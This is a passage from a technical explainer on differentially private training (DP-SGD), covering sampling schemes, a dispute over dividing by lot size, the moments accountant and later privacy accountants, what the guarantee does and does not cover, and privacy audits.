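Truncation requires the small addition to δ given earlier. Let η be the probability that any lot in the run exceeds B. The truncated run and an exact Poisson run are identical unless that happens, so the probability of any outcome differs between them by at most η. Replacing the truncated run with the exact one on the first dataset therefore adds up to η. The ordinary guarantee then applies to the exact run, and switching back to the truncated run on the second dataset adds up to e^ε η, because the guarantee multiplies that dataset's probabilities by e^ε. The total addition is η(1 + e^ε). Chua and colleagues suggest choosing B so that this is at most a hundred-thousandth of δ, which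 leaves σ almost unchanged.

The remaining obstacle is random access to data that don't fit in memory. They solve this by randomly choosing the steps for each example, rather than the examples for each step. A cluster of machines sorts the examples by step, and each lot is then padded or trimmed. Training can then read the finished lots in order.

They tested the method on about 46 million records of online advertisements, with a model that predicts whether a user will click. At the same σ, Poisson sampling and shuffling gave similar accuracy. With the extra noise that the lower bound requires, shuffling did worse than Poisson sampling at small ε but slightly better at large ε, where Poisson sampling needs more noise. Without any privacy, Poisson sampling did worse than shuffling, perhaps because some examples are never used in training.

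Newer schemes try to keep the convenience of shuffling. In Balls-and-Bins, which Ertan and van Dijk describe, each example still appears once per epoch, but it goes to a random lot independently of the others. Lot sizes therefore vary, so knowing the other examples' lots no longer reveals the target's.

No sampling scheme makes up for very low noise, however. Ertan and van Dijk proved that if a shuffled epoch has M lots and σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), the worst-case attacker has a large advantage. For 10,000 lots the threshold is 0.23, and below it the attacker can guess correctly at least 73% of the time. The same limit holds for Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

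### Dividing by the lot size

A dispute from May 2026 concerns a smaller detail of Algorithm 1, the step that divides the noisy sum by L. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard proof covers the noisy sum, while programs release an average. They examine programs that divide by the expected lot size qN, by the actual number of examples in the lot, or by qN rounded down to a whole number. According to their review of the code, Opacus has rounded down since version 1.0.

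The divisor used to average the noisy gradient sum can reveal the size of the dataset. Under add/remove adjacency, the two datasets have N and N + 1 examples. If q is fixed and the program divides by q times the size of the dataset, the noise on the average has standard deviation σC/(qN) for one dataset and σC/(q(N + 1)) for the other. Each parameter has its own noise draw, so if the model has many parameters, an attacker can estimate this standard deviation very precisely. The leak therefore grows with the number of parameters, whereas the standard guarantee doesn't depend on that number.

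A simple case shows that they are right in principle. Suppose every gradient is zero, so each update is pure noise. With the 71,010 parameters of the 2016 MNIST network, one update lets an attacker estimate the noise's standard deviation to within about 0.27%. Adding one image to 60,000 changes that standard deviation by only 0.0017%, so the attacker learns almost nothing. But over 10,000 updates the estimate becomes a hundred times more precise, and the attacker can tell the two datasets apart about 62% of the time. At σ = 4 and q = 0.01, the standard analysis puts the limit at about 55%.

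Rounding the divisor qN down removes the leak in some cases and makes it much larger in others. With q = 0.01, datasets of 60,000 and 60,001 images both give a divisor of 600. But removing one image from the 60,000 gives 599.99, which rounds down to 599. The noise then changes by 0.17%, and the attacker is right 62% of the time after a single update, while the limit under the standard analysis is 50.05%. This case is common because people usually choose q so that qN is a whole number.

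The audits by Wang and colleagues are less informative than this calculation. They tested four published methods, three of which rely on Opacus, on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and in all four they found more leakage than the standard guarantee allows. But the adjacent datasets had four and five examples, σ was 10, and training lasted one step. Going from four examples to five shrinks the noise by a fifth, which is easy for an attacker to detect across more than 20,000 parameters. They also ran the three Opacus methods on version 0.15.0, which none of the three had used, to match the divisor that the papers describe. A separate test of one method with its own version of Opacus compared three examples with four at q = 0.5. The rounded divisor was 1 for three examples and 2 for four, so the noise halved.

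Wang and colleagues chose such tiny datasets because their attack takes too much computation on large ones. For datasets of realistic size, they plotted limits on the guarantee that their proof can give. A weak guarantee shows only that the proof doesn't rule out a leak.

The objection does not apply if the divisor is a constant. If the program uses L = 600 and q = 0.01, fixed in advance, whether it receives 59,999 images or 60,000, an attacker can multiply the average by 600 to recover the noisy sum. The average therefore reveals exactly as much as the sum. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that equal divisors restore the standard guarantee.

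Algorithm 1 as printed takes L as an input, so its divisor is constant, but the sampling probability q = L/N changes with the dataset. Removing one example slightly raises every other example's chance of entering the lot. The standard proof doesn't cover this change because it keeps q fixed. Lebeda and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the lot size as public knowledge.

Replacement and zero-out adjacency also remove the difficulty when the divisor is qN, rounded or not, because both datasets have the same N. They don't remove it for programs that divide by the actual size of each lot. That size varies at random from step to step, and an attacker who could infer it from the noise would know something about who was in the lot, as with lots of fixed size. Chua and colleagues specify that under Poisson sampling the program should divide by the expected lot size instead.

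## The moments accountant

Each step of DP-SGD uses up some privacy, and a procedure called a privacy accountant tracks the total. Frank McSherry introduced the idea, and Abadi and colleagues built a much more accurate version, the moments accountant. Their running example has a sampling rate q of 0.01, a noise multiplier σ of 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 10,000 steps (100 epochs), and assumes Poisson sampling and add/remove adjacency.

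### Adding up the steps as (ε, δ) pairs

The classical Gaussian theorem gives a step with σ = 4 an ε of √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/4, which is 1.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵, if the example is certain to be in the lot. Sampling each example with probability q = 0.01 reduces ε to about 0.0121, by the simple rule ε′ = qε, and reduces δ to 10⁻⁷. Under basic composition, 10,000 steps add up to ε = 121 and δ = 0.001. That ε is too large to be useful, and the δ is a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁵.

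The best general tool in 2016 was the strong composition theorem of Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), also known as advanced composition. In the form given in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), k procedures that each satisfy (ε₀, δ₀)-differential privacy together satisfy (ε, kδ₀ + δ′)-differential privacy for any δ′ > 0, where

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\,\varepsilon_0\,(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)$$

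The first term grows with √k because the losses of different steps partly cancel. The second accounts for their small positive average. In the example, splitting δ equally between δ′ and the steps gives each step ε₀ = 0.0146 after sampling, and the two terms are 7.21 and 2.14. Their sum, 9.35, is nearly equal to the 9.34 that Abadi and colleagues report for strong composition.

The figure of 9.34 for strong composition is itself too low. Before accounting for sampling, each of these steps has an ε of 1.46, which is too large for the classical theorem to apply. At that size, the rule ε′ = qε also understates the ε after sampling by more than half. With the exact sampling formula and Balle and Wang's exact condition for Gaussian noise, strong composition gives an ε of about 17.

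The theorem is loose because it uses only one (ε₀, δ₀) pair for each step. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) points out that a single Gaussian step satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, with a smaller δ for every larger ε. Using only one pair discards the information that most privacy losses are tiny and large ones are extremely rare.

### The privacy loss

The moments accountant tracks the distribution of the loss more closely. For adjacent datasets d and d′, the privacy loss of a procedure M at an output o is

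$$c(o) = \ln\frac{\Pr[M(d)=o]}{\Pr[M(d')=o]}$$

For continuous outputs such as noisy gradients, densities replace the probabilities. A loss of 0 means that the output is equally likely under both datasets, and a loss of 1 means that it is about 2.7 times as likely under d as under the other. The loss is random because the output is random. In the coin-tossing survey described earlier, a respondent whose true answer is yes replies "yes" with probability 3/4, for a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and "no" with probability 1/4, for a loss of −1.1.

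For a DP-SGD step, suppose that C = 1 and the example's clipped gradient is 1 along some axis. Let z be the noisy sum along that axis, minus the other examples' contribution. If the example is certain to be in the lot, the loss is (2z − 1)/(2σ²). If it enters with probability q, the loss is

$$c(z) = \ln\!\left(1-q+q\,e^{(2z-1)/(2\sigma^2)}\right)$$

With q = 0.01 and σ = 4, the losses are tiny:

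| Value of z | Privacy loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.0060 |
| 16 | 0.0162 |

A z of 16 is very rare because it is four standard deviations of the noise from zero. The loss can't fall below ln 0.99 ≈ −0.01, however negative z is. The loss at each step has an average of about 0.000003 and a standard deviation of about 0.0025. Over 10,000 steps, the average adds up to 0.03 and the standard deviation grows a hundredfold, to 0.25. The total loss of a typical run is therefore within a few tenths of zero, far below 9.34.

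### Log moments add up

To bound the total rigorously, Abadi and colleagues use the log moment of the loss,

$$\alpha_M(\lambda;\mathrm{aux},d,d') = \ln \mathbb{E}_{o\sim M(\mathrm{aux},d)}\!\left[e^{\lambda c(o)}\right]$$

and write α(λ) for its maximum over all adjacent pairs and all values of aux, the auxiliary input. In DP-SGD, aux consists of the outputs of all earlier steps. A larger λ gives more weight to rare, large losses. One step therefore has a whole curve of values α(1), α(2) and so on, instead of a single pair (ε₀, δ₀).

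For one survey reply with λ = 1, the average of e^c is 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 2.33, so the log moment is 0.85. If the respondent answers twice, flipping new coins each time, e^c is 9 with probability 9/16, 1 with probability 6/16 and 1/9 with probability 1/16. The average is then 5.44, the square of the average for one reply, so the log moment exactly doubles.

The same holds for adaptive steps, as an upper bound. The probability of a sequence of outputs is a product of conditional probabilities, so the loss of the whole sequence is the sum of the losses of its steps. For two steps with losses c₁ and c₂,

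$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda(c_1+c_2)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{o_1}\!\left[e^{\lambda c_1}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda c_2}\mid o_1\right]\right] \le e^{\alpha_1(\lambda)}\,e^{\alpha_2(\lambda)}$$

The second step may depend on the first output o₁, because α₂(λ) is the maximum over every possible o₁. Taking logarithms and repeating the argument for T steps gives α(λ) ≤ Σ αᵢ(λ). When DP-SGD uses the same settings at every step, α(λ) is at most T times the value for one step.

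### From moments back to (ε, δ)

The second property turns the total into an ordinary guarantee. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average, and applied to e^{λc} it gives

$$\Pr[c\ge\varepsilon] = \Pr\!\left[e^{\lambda c}\ge e^{\lambda\varepsilon}\right] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda c}]}{e^{\lambda\varepsilon}} \le e^{\alpha(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon}$$

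Let B be the set of outputs whose loss is at least ε. Outside B, every output is at most e^ε times as likely under d as under d′. For any set S of outputs, therefore,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(d')\in S] + \Pr[M(d)\in B]$$

This is the definition of differential privacy, with δ equal to the probability of B. Since the bound holds for every positive λ, the accountant can use the best one:

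$$\delta = \min_{\lambda}\, e^{\alpha(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon = \min_{\lambda}\frac{\alpha(\lambda)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

The moments accountant converts its bound to an (ε, δ) guarantee only once, after all the steps. Strong composition adds to δ twice, first when it describes each Gaussian step by a pair (ε₀, δ₀) and again when it bounds the sum of the privacy losses.

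### One step as a one-dimensional problem

It remains to find α(λ) for one step. As explained earlier, only the coordinate along the example's clipped gradient matters. In units of C, the worst gradient has length 1. Without the example, the output has density μ₀, that of the normal distribution N(0, σ²). With it, the output has the mixture density

$$\mu = (1-q)\,\mu_0 + q\,\mu_1$$

where μ₁ is the density of N(1, σ²). The definition of differential privacy applies in both directions, so α(λ) is the logarithm of the larger of two averages: that of (μ/μ₀)^λ when z comes from μ, and that of (μ₀/μ)^λ when z comes from μ₀.

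Abadi and colleagues reduced the problem to this case by treating the other examples' contribution as zero. This step needed more justification because the other examples also enter the lot at random, and Mironov, Talwar and Zhang supplied it in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019). For any fixed choice of the other examples, subtracting the sum of their gradients leaves the two densities above. Averaging over the choices can't produce a larger divergence than the worst single choice. A gradient shorter than 1 can't increase the divergence either, because it has the same effect as a gradient of length 1 with more noise. They also proved that the first of the two averages is always at least as large as the second, so an accountant needs to compute only the first.

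### The moment bound

Abadi and colleagues proved that if σ ≥ 1, q < 1/(16σ) and λ is a positive integer no larger than σ² ln(1/(qσ)), then one step satisfies

$$\alpha(\lambda) \le \frac{q^2\lambda(\lambda+1)}{(1-q)\sigma^2} + O\!\left(\frac{q^3\lambda^3}{\sigma^3}\right)$$

The example meets these conditions, because 1/(16σ) is 0.0156 and λ may go up to 51.

The proof rewrites the average of (μ/μ₀)^λ under μ as the average of (μ/μ₀)^{λ+1} under μ₀. The ratio μ/μ₀ equals 1 + q(r − 1), where r = μ₁/μ₀, so the binomial theorem expands the average into

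$$1 + (\lambda+1)\,q\,\mathbb{E}[r-1] + \binom{\lambda+1}{2}q^2\,\mathbb{E}[(r-1)^2] + \binom{\lambda+1}{3}q^3\,\mathbb{E}[(r-1)^3] + \dots$$

The average of r under μ₀ is the total area under μ₁, which is 1, so the term in q vanishes. This is why the privacy cost of a sampled step falls with q² instead of q. The average of (r − 1)² is e^{1/σ²} − 1, which gives the leading term

$$\alpha(\lambda) \approx \frac{q^2\lambda(\lambda+1)}{2}\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)$$

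For σ ≥ 1, e^{1/σ²} − 1 is at most 2/σ², which gives the bound above. This replacement loosens the bound by up to a factor of 2 when σ is large. The factor 1/(1 − q) comes from the other direction, where μ is in the denominator and the proof uses μ ≥ (1 − q)μ₀.

The conditions keep the later terms small. The term in qᵗ contains a factor of about e^{t(t−1)/(2σ²)}, which eventually grows faster than qᵗ shrinks, so λ must not be too large. In the example with λ = 19, the terms in q², q³ and q⁴ are 0.001225, 0.0000145 and 0.0000008.

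### The example by hand

With T = 10,000 and q = 0.01, q²T is exactly 1. Since (e^{1/16} − 1)/2 = 0.0322, the total log moment is about 0.0322 λ(λ + 1). With ln(1/δ) = 11.51, the conversion gives

$$\varepsilon \approx 0.0322\,(\lambda+1) + \frac{11.51}{\lambda}$$

| λ | First term | Second term | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.51 |
| 19 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
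| 32 | 1.06 | 0.36 | 1.42 |

A small λ barely uses the fact that large losses are rare, while a large λ gives too much weight to the most extreme losses. The best λ is near √(11.51/0.0322) ≈ 19, where the two terms are about equal, and gives ε = 1.25.

Abadi and colleagues computed the moments by numerical integration and reported ε = 1.26. The small difference comes from the terms in q³ and beyond. The main term of their moment bound, which has 1/(0.99 × 16) = 0.0631 in place of 0.0322, gives ε of about 1.77 at λ = 14. The printed bound is therefore useful for showing how ε scales but not for reporting its value, especially since the constant in its O(·) term is unspecified.

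At 400 epochs, the total log moment is four times as large as at 100 epochs, and ε roughly doubles under the moments accountant. The hand calculation gives ε ≈ 2.57. "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" reports 2.55 with the moments accountant and 24.22 with strong composition.

Their program computed α(λ) for λ up to 32, which they found sufficient for their settings. Shorter runs need larger values of λ for the tightest bound. For 10 epochs of the same training, the best λ is near 60 and gives ε ≈ 0.40, whereas stopping at 32 gives 0.47. The larger ε is still valid, because any λ gives a correct bound.

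The program records the privacy loss of each step before computing the gradient, and it can report the ε accumulated so far at any time. Using that ε to decide when to stop training requires a more careful analysis, because the composition theorems assume settings chosen in advance. "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" avoided the problem by fixing the number of steps and the privacy parameters before training.

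### Theorem 1

The general result is Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper. There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for any ε < c₁q²T and any δ > 0, Algorithm 1 is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\sigma \ge c_2\,\frac{q\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof takes the total log moment to be at most Tq²λ²/σ² and divides the exponent λε into two halves. The first half must be at least as large as this bound, so Tq²λ²/σ² ≤ λε/2. The second must be large enough that e^{−λε/2} ≤ δ. Some λ meets both requirements exactly when σ ≥ 2q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε, so c₂ is about 2 in this argument. In the example, this gives ε ≈ 1.70.

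The restriction on ε comes from the largest λ for which the moment bound holds. At the smallest permitted σ, the proof requires λ = εσ²/(2q²T). This stays below σ² ln(1/(qσ)) only if ε is at most 2q²T ln(1/(qσ)), where c₁ absorbs the logarithm. Since q²T is the sampling rate times the number of epochs, ten epochs at q = 0.001 give q²T = 0.01, and with σ near 1 the limit on ε is about 0.14. The theorem therefore doesn't cover short training on a large dataset at ε = 1, but a numerical accountant can.

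Strong composition would require σ to be of the order of q√(T ln(1/δ) ln(T/δ))/ε. The moments accountant reduces the required σ by a factor of √ln(T/δ), up to constants, which is about 4.6 in the example. For a given σ, it gives a smaller ε. It also avoids the increase in δ under strong composition, which adds a δ₀ for each step.

### Concentrated and Rényi differential privacy

Researchers soon based new definitions of privacy on the same moments. Dwork and Rothblum proposed concentrated differential privacy in 2016, and Bun and Steinke reformulated it the same year as zero-concentrated differential privacy. Zero-concentrated differential privacy requires a single number ρ to satisfy α(λ) ≤ ρλ(λ + 1) for every λ > 0. A Gaussian step without sampling satisfies this with ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the ρ values of successive steps add up.

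A sampled step doesn't fit this definition well. In the worked example, its log moment is about 0.0000032 λ(λ + 1) at moderate λ. Once λ exceeds about 2σ² ln(1/q) = 147, the rare case in which the training example is in the lot dominates, and the moment climbs towards that of an unsampled step. A single ρ valid for every λ must therefore be about as large as the unsampled value of 0.031, which is nearly ten thousand times the coefficient at moderate λ.

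Mironov's Rényi differential privacy avoids this by setting a separate limit for each λ. It bounds the Rényi divergence between the outputs on adjacent datasets. This divergence measures the distance between two distributions and depends on a number called the order. At order λ + 1, the divergence equals α(λ)/λ, so the moments accountant is a Rényi accountant. Abadi and colleagues noted the close relation in 2016, citing a private communication from Mironov, one of the seven co-authors.

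Mironov and colleagues then replaced the numerical integration with an exact sum. When λ is a whole number, one step has

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \ln\sum_{k=0}^{\lambda+1}\binom{\lambda+1}{k}(1-q)^{\lambda+1-k}q^k\,e^{k(k-1)/(2\sigma^2)}$$

A program can evaluate this without integrating a function whose size varies enormously over the real line. They also gave a convergent series for fractional orders. In the example with λ = 19, ten thousand steps add up to 12.40, so ε = (12.40 + 11.51)/19 = 1.26, matching the 2016 figure. They also proved a simple bound with an explicit constant, α(λ) ≤ 2q²λ(λ + 1)/σ² for q ≤ 1/5, σ ≥ 4 and a limited range of λ. This bound is about four times the leading term and would give ε ≈ 2.5 here, so the exact sum is better for reporting.

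### A better conversion

The accountant also loses accuracy when Markov's inequality converts the moments to ε. The argument above adds to δ the whole probability of every output whose loss exceeds ε. This is more than the definition requires. An output with loss c > ε violates the inequality only by a fraction 1 − e^{ε−c} of its probability, so a loss just above ε costs almost nothing. Maximising that fraction against Markov's exponential gives

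$$1-e^{\varepsilon-c} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda+1}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}\right)^{\lambda} e^{\lambda(c-\varepsilon)}$$

The factor in front of the exponential also multiplies δ. At λ = 16 it is about 1/45, so for the same ε, δ is about 45 times smaller than the value from Markov's inequality. For δ = 10⁻⁵ in the example, ε falls from 1.26 to 1.04 at λ = 16, with no change to the training run.

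*The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) gives a conversion that is strictly better than the standard one. In *A Better Bound Gives a Hundred Rounds* (2020), Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues worked out the best possible conversion from a single moment and found that it can allow about a hundred more training steps for the same privacy budget. They credit Borja Balle and colleagues with the slightly weaker formula used here.

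*Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the best possible conversion from the Rényi values at all orders together, so any tighter result would need information about the procedure beyond those values.

### Gaussian differential privacy

Another line of work describes privacy as a statistical test in which an attacker sees the output and must decide whether it came from d or d′. The attacker can make two kinds of error, choosing d when the truth is d′ or the reverse. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) introduced f-differential privacy, which gives the lowest possible rate of one error for every rate of the other. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if this test is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1).

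A single DP-SGD step without sampling satisfies this definition with μ = 1/σ, and T such steps combine exactly to μ = √T/σ. The example would then have μ = 25, and the attacker would almost always be right. With sampling, the exact error curve of the whole run has no simple formula. But the total privacy loss is a sum of many small random terms, so by a central limit theorem the run behaves approximately like one Gaussian step. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) used this to give a closed formula for DP-SGD and to argue for adding less noise at the same ε.

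The value of μ is the standard deviation of the total loss. Each step contributes a standard deviation of about q√(e^{1/σ²} − 1), so

$$\mu \approx q\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)} = 0.254$$

Together, the 10,000 sampled steps are therefore about as revealing as one unsampled step with a noise multiplier of 1/0.254 = 3.94. Converting μ with Balle and Wang's exact condition gives an ε of about 0.94 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

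This 0.94 is an approximation, not a bound. The true distribution of the loss has a slightly longer positive tail than a normal distribution. A saddle-point approximation that accounts for this tail gives about 0.947, so the central-limit value is slightly too low, which overstates the privacy.

The error can be much larger when the noise is low and the sampling rate is small. For one epoch of 10,000 lots at σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a setting from Chua and colleagues' comparison of Poisson sampling with shuffling, the central-limit formula gives ε ≈ 0.28, but the true value lies between 1 and 1.96. Most of the risk there comes from a single step in which the example enters the lot and the noise pushes the sum further in its direction. The formula underestimates this risk because the central limit theorem describes the combined effect of many small losses.

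### Privacy loss distributions

Numerical accountants track the whole distribution of the privacy loss, so they need neither the Markov step nor the normal approximation. The loss of a run is the sum of the losses of its steps, so its distribution is the convolution of theirs, as *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) explains. The exact δ for any ε is then the average of max(0, 1 − e^{ε−c}) over the run's privacy loss c.

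In the survey, if a respondent answers twice and their true answer is yes, the total loss is 2.20 with probability 9/16, 0 with probability 6/16 and −2.20 with probability 1/16. At ε = 2, only the first of these losses exceeds ε, so δ = 9/16 × (1 − e^{2−2.20}) ≈ 0.10. The moments accountant gives δ = 0.74 even with the best λ.

For DP-SGD the loss is continuous, and a program has to approximate its distribution. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela, 2019) evaluates the density of one step's loss at equally spaced points from −L to L. The fast Fourier transform turns a convolution into a multiplication, so to combine 10,000 identical steps the program raises each transformed value to the power 10,000 and transforms the result back. It then computes δ as a sum over the grid and finds the ε for a given δ by Newton's method.

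The width of the grid and cutting the distribution off at L both introduce errors. Koskela and colleagues control the cut-off error with the moment generating function of the loss, the same quantity that the moments accountant tracks. They use it to bound only a negligible tail, so the looseness of the bound hardly matters. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) added rigorous upper and lower bounds on δ. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) treats the same idea in terms of privacy loss random variables, a pair for each procedure, which add up under composition.

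Koskela and colleagues plotted exact curves at q = 0.01 for noise multipliers (σ) of 1, 2 and 3, but not for 4, the value in the 2016 example. By the saddle-point approximation, an exact calculation for σ = 4 should give an ε of about 0.95, a quarter less than the original 1.26. Alternatively, a run can keep ε at 1.26 and reduce σ from 4 to about 3.1.

*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) describes privacy loss distributions as a common way to analyse DP-SGD, with open-source software to compute them. Rényi accountants are also still used, and Opacus and JAX-Privacy include both kinds of accountant, according to Bok's *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026).

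Bok shows that a Rényi accountant can sometimes give a smaller ε than one that tracks the whole loss distribution. Each accountant replaces the training step with a pair of worst-case distributions, such as μ₀ and μ for Poisson sampling. If both use the same pair, the one that tracks the whole distribution is always at least as tight. For fixed-size lots under replacement adjacency, however, the worst pair depends on ε. An accountant that tracks the whole distribution needs one pair that covers every ε, so it has to combine two different cases, and the resulting pair is worse than any real one. A Rényi accountant can use the worst pair for each order separately.

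The Rényi accountant's advantage grows with the number of steps, though it doesn't appear at every setting. Bok derives limits for long runs with small sampling rates. At σ = 4 and q²T = 1, as in the 2016 example, the limit is ε ≈ 2.57 for the accountants that keep the whole distribution and at most 2.40 for the new Rényi bound. Both are well above 0.95, mainly because replacement adjacency doubles the sensitivity.

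## What the guarantee covers

A privacy accountant computes two numbers for a training run, ε and δ, which limit what an attacker can learn about one training example. Their practical meaning depends on who the attacker is and how many examples each person contributed.

### The attacker in the proof

Abadi and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who reads the parameters, knows the training procedure and may control all the training data except the protected example. Ertan and van Dijk describe how, at each step, such an attacker can multiply the noisy average by the lot size and subtract the other examples' clipped gradients. This leaves either pure noise or noise plus the protected example's clipped gradient. Learning more about the other people in the dataset doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the attacker knows all their data.

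The guarantee also holds against someone who sees every intermediate update, because the moments accountant bounds the privacy loss of the whole sequence of noisy updates. Anyone with the sequence can compute the final model, so the model can't reveal more than the sequence does. A company could publish the parameters after every step without changing ε. In federated learning, the participating devices may see these intermediate models.

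The guarantee does not cover values computed from the private data without added noise. Anyone who can read the training machine's memory can see the raw gradients, so the proof assumes that the organisation doing the training is trustworthy. A loss curve or validation score computed from private data is a separate release with its own privacy loss.

### ε as odds

By Bayes' rule, an attacker's odds after seeing the output equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of the output's probabilities with and without the example. Ignoring δ, differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε. An attacker who starts 50% certain that the training data include a person's example can therefore reach a certainty of at most

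$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The table also shows the limit for an attacker who starts at 1%.

| ε | Limit from 50% | Limit from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives about 86% for ε = 2, but its own formula gives 88%. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone would let an attacker go from a 1% suspicion to near certainty.

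The limit applies to the most revealing output that training could produce, and most outputs reveal much less. In the accountant's running example, where ε = 1.26, an attacker who starts at even odds could become up to 78% certain, but even the best possible attacker would guess right in only about 55% of runs. δ raises this average success rate by at most δ/(1 + e^ε), which is negligible, but it also permits very rare outputs that reveal more than ε allows.

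### One example is not one person

The unit that Abadi and colleagues protected was one image with its label. If a person contributed k examples, an attacker can compare training with all k against training with none. Jagielski and colleagues state the standard rule for this case, which multiplies ε by k and δ by

$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

If ε is 1.26 and δ is 10⁻⁵ for one example, two examples have a joint ε of 2.52 and a δ of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. For ten examples, ε is 12.6 and δ exceeds 1, so the guarantee is meaningless. Accounting for all ten together, with the central-limit approximation, gives an ε of about 13.5 at the original δ, so a better proof would not remove the weakness.

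The guarantee applies to each training example separately, which matters for the face-recognition models that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked, where each class is one person. Someone with fifty photographs in the training set would get little protection from a guarantee about any single photograph. Developers can protect people instead by clipping each person's whole contribution, as federated methods do, but they need to know which examples belong to whom.

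Duplicates weaken the guarantee. If a message appears in the data twenty times, removing one copy leaves nineteen, so a guarantee that covers a single copy gives the message little protection. Removing exact copies before training helps, but it misses near-copies such as cropped photographs and quoted emails. Text also mentions people who didn't write it. Google's VaultGemma protects individual sequences of text, so a fact about someone that recurs in many sequences has weaker protection.

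### What other people's data reveal

Differential privacy compares training with a person's example in the data to training without it. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the model would learn either way. Suppose a model trained on medical records learns that smokers who take a certain drug have many more strokes. An insurer who knows that a customer smokes and takes the drug can use the model to raise that customer's premium. This harms the customer, but it would have happened even if their record had never been in the data.

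The guarantee deliberately allows a model to learn general patterns about people, since a model that learned none would be useless. As a result, ε does not measure how accurately a model can predict a sensitive attribute. A private model may correctly predict someone's illness because it has learned a pattern from thousands of other patients.

### The cost of choosing settings

The ε of a training run covers only that run. Developers usually train many times, with different learning rates and clipping norms, and keep the model that does best on held-out data. If those runs use private data, the choice of model also reveals something about that data.

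Abadi and colleagues point out that the log moments of separate training runs can be added up. Ten runs at the settings of the running example have ten times the log moments of one, so ε rises from 1.26 to about 4.2. That ε covers publishing all ten models, so a developer who publishes only the best one should be able to get a smaller ε.

"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" uses a theorem of Gupta and colleagues in Appendix D to account for the privacy lost in tuning hyperparameters. A program repeatedly picks one of K settings at random, trains a private model and counts how many validation examples it labels correctly. If training is ε-differentially private and some setting reaches a target count Q, the search returns a model that probably comes close to Q, and the whole search is (ε + 8ε′)-differentially private. The parameter ε′ controls the accuracy of the search. With K = 10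 and ε′ = 0.25, the search adds 2 to ε, and there is at most a 1% chance that the result falls short of Q by more than about 133 examples, or 1.3 percentage points on a validation set of 10,000.

The search cannot be run in practice because the theorem requires (1/(ε′βp))² ln(1/(ε′βp)) runs, where β is the chance of failure and p = 1/K. In this example that is about 130 million runs. The theorem as stated also requires δ = 0, which DP-SGD does not satisfy. It still shows that a search need not add much privacy loss.

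*Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2022) gives a practical method for private tuning. The developer draws the number of runs at random, picks a random setting for each run, and publishes only the best model. Suppose a run gives a poor model with probability 0.2 on one dataset and 0.1 on an adjacent one. With exactly ten runs, the published model is poor only if all ten are, so the two probabilities differ by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a poor model is strong evidence about which dataset was used. If the number of runs is random and often equals 1, a poor published model usually comes from a short search, which makes the factor much smaller. For a logarithmic distribution with an average of ten runs, it is about 2.1.

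Papernot and Steinke's theorem gives this kind of search an ε of about 2.0 at the running example's settings, compared with 1.26 for one run and 4.2 for ten published runs. The theorem doesn't cover a developer who looks at the results and then decides to try a few more settings. They also show that tuning with non-private runs can leak information, even if the final run is private.

### Exact noise and correct code

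The proof is for Gaussian noise with infinitely many decimal places, but computers store numbers to a fixed precision. If one dataset gives 0 and another gives 1, adding noise to each can therefore produce slightly different sets of possible values. An output that only one dataset can produce identifies that dataset with certainty, however large the noise. Ilya Mironov demonstrated an attack of this kind on Laplace noise in 2012. Noise that takes only whole-number values, such as the discrete Gaussian, avoids the problem because a program can sample it exactly.

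Ordinary programming errors are a more common danger. The accountant computes ε from the settings the programmer enters, so it can't detect code that adds too little noise. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained models and so found the 4,096-fold error described earlier. Such an attack gives a lower bound on ε that doesn't depend on the proof or the programmer's intentions.

### The first audits

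Jagielski and colleagues designed their audit to measure how much of the proved ε an attack could demonstrate. They trained 500 models on a dataset and 500 on a copy in which k planted examples replaced ordinary ones, then tested whether each model had learned the planted examples. Let p₀ be the rate at which the test flags models from one dataset and p₁ the rate for the other. Since (ε, 0)-differential privacy limits p₀/p₁ to e^{kε}, the audit reports

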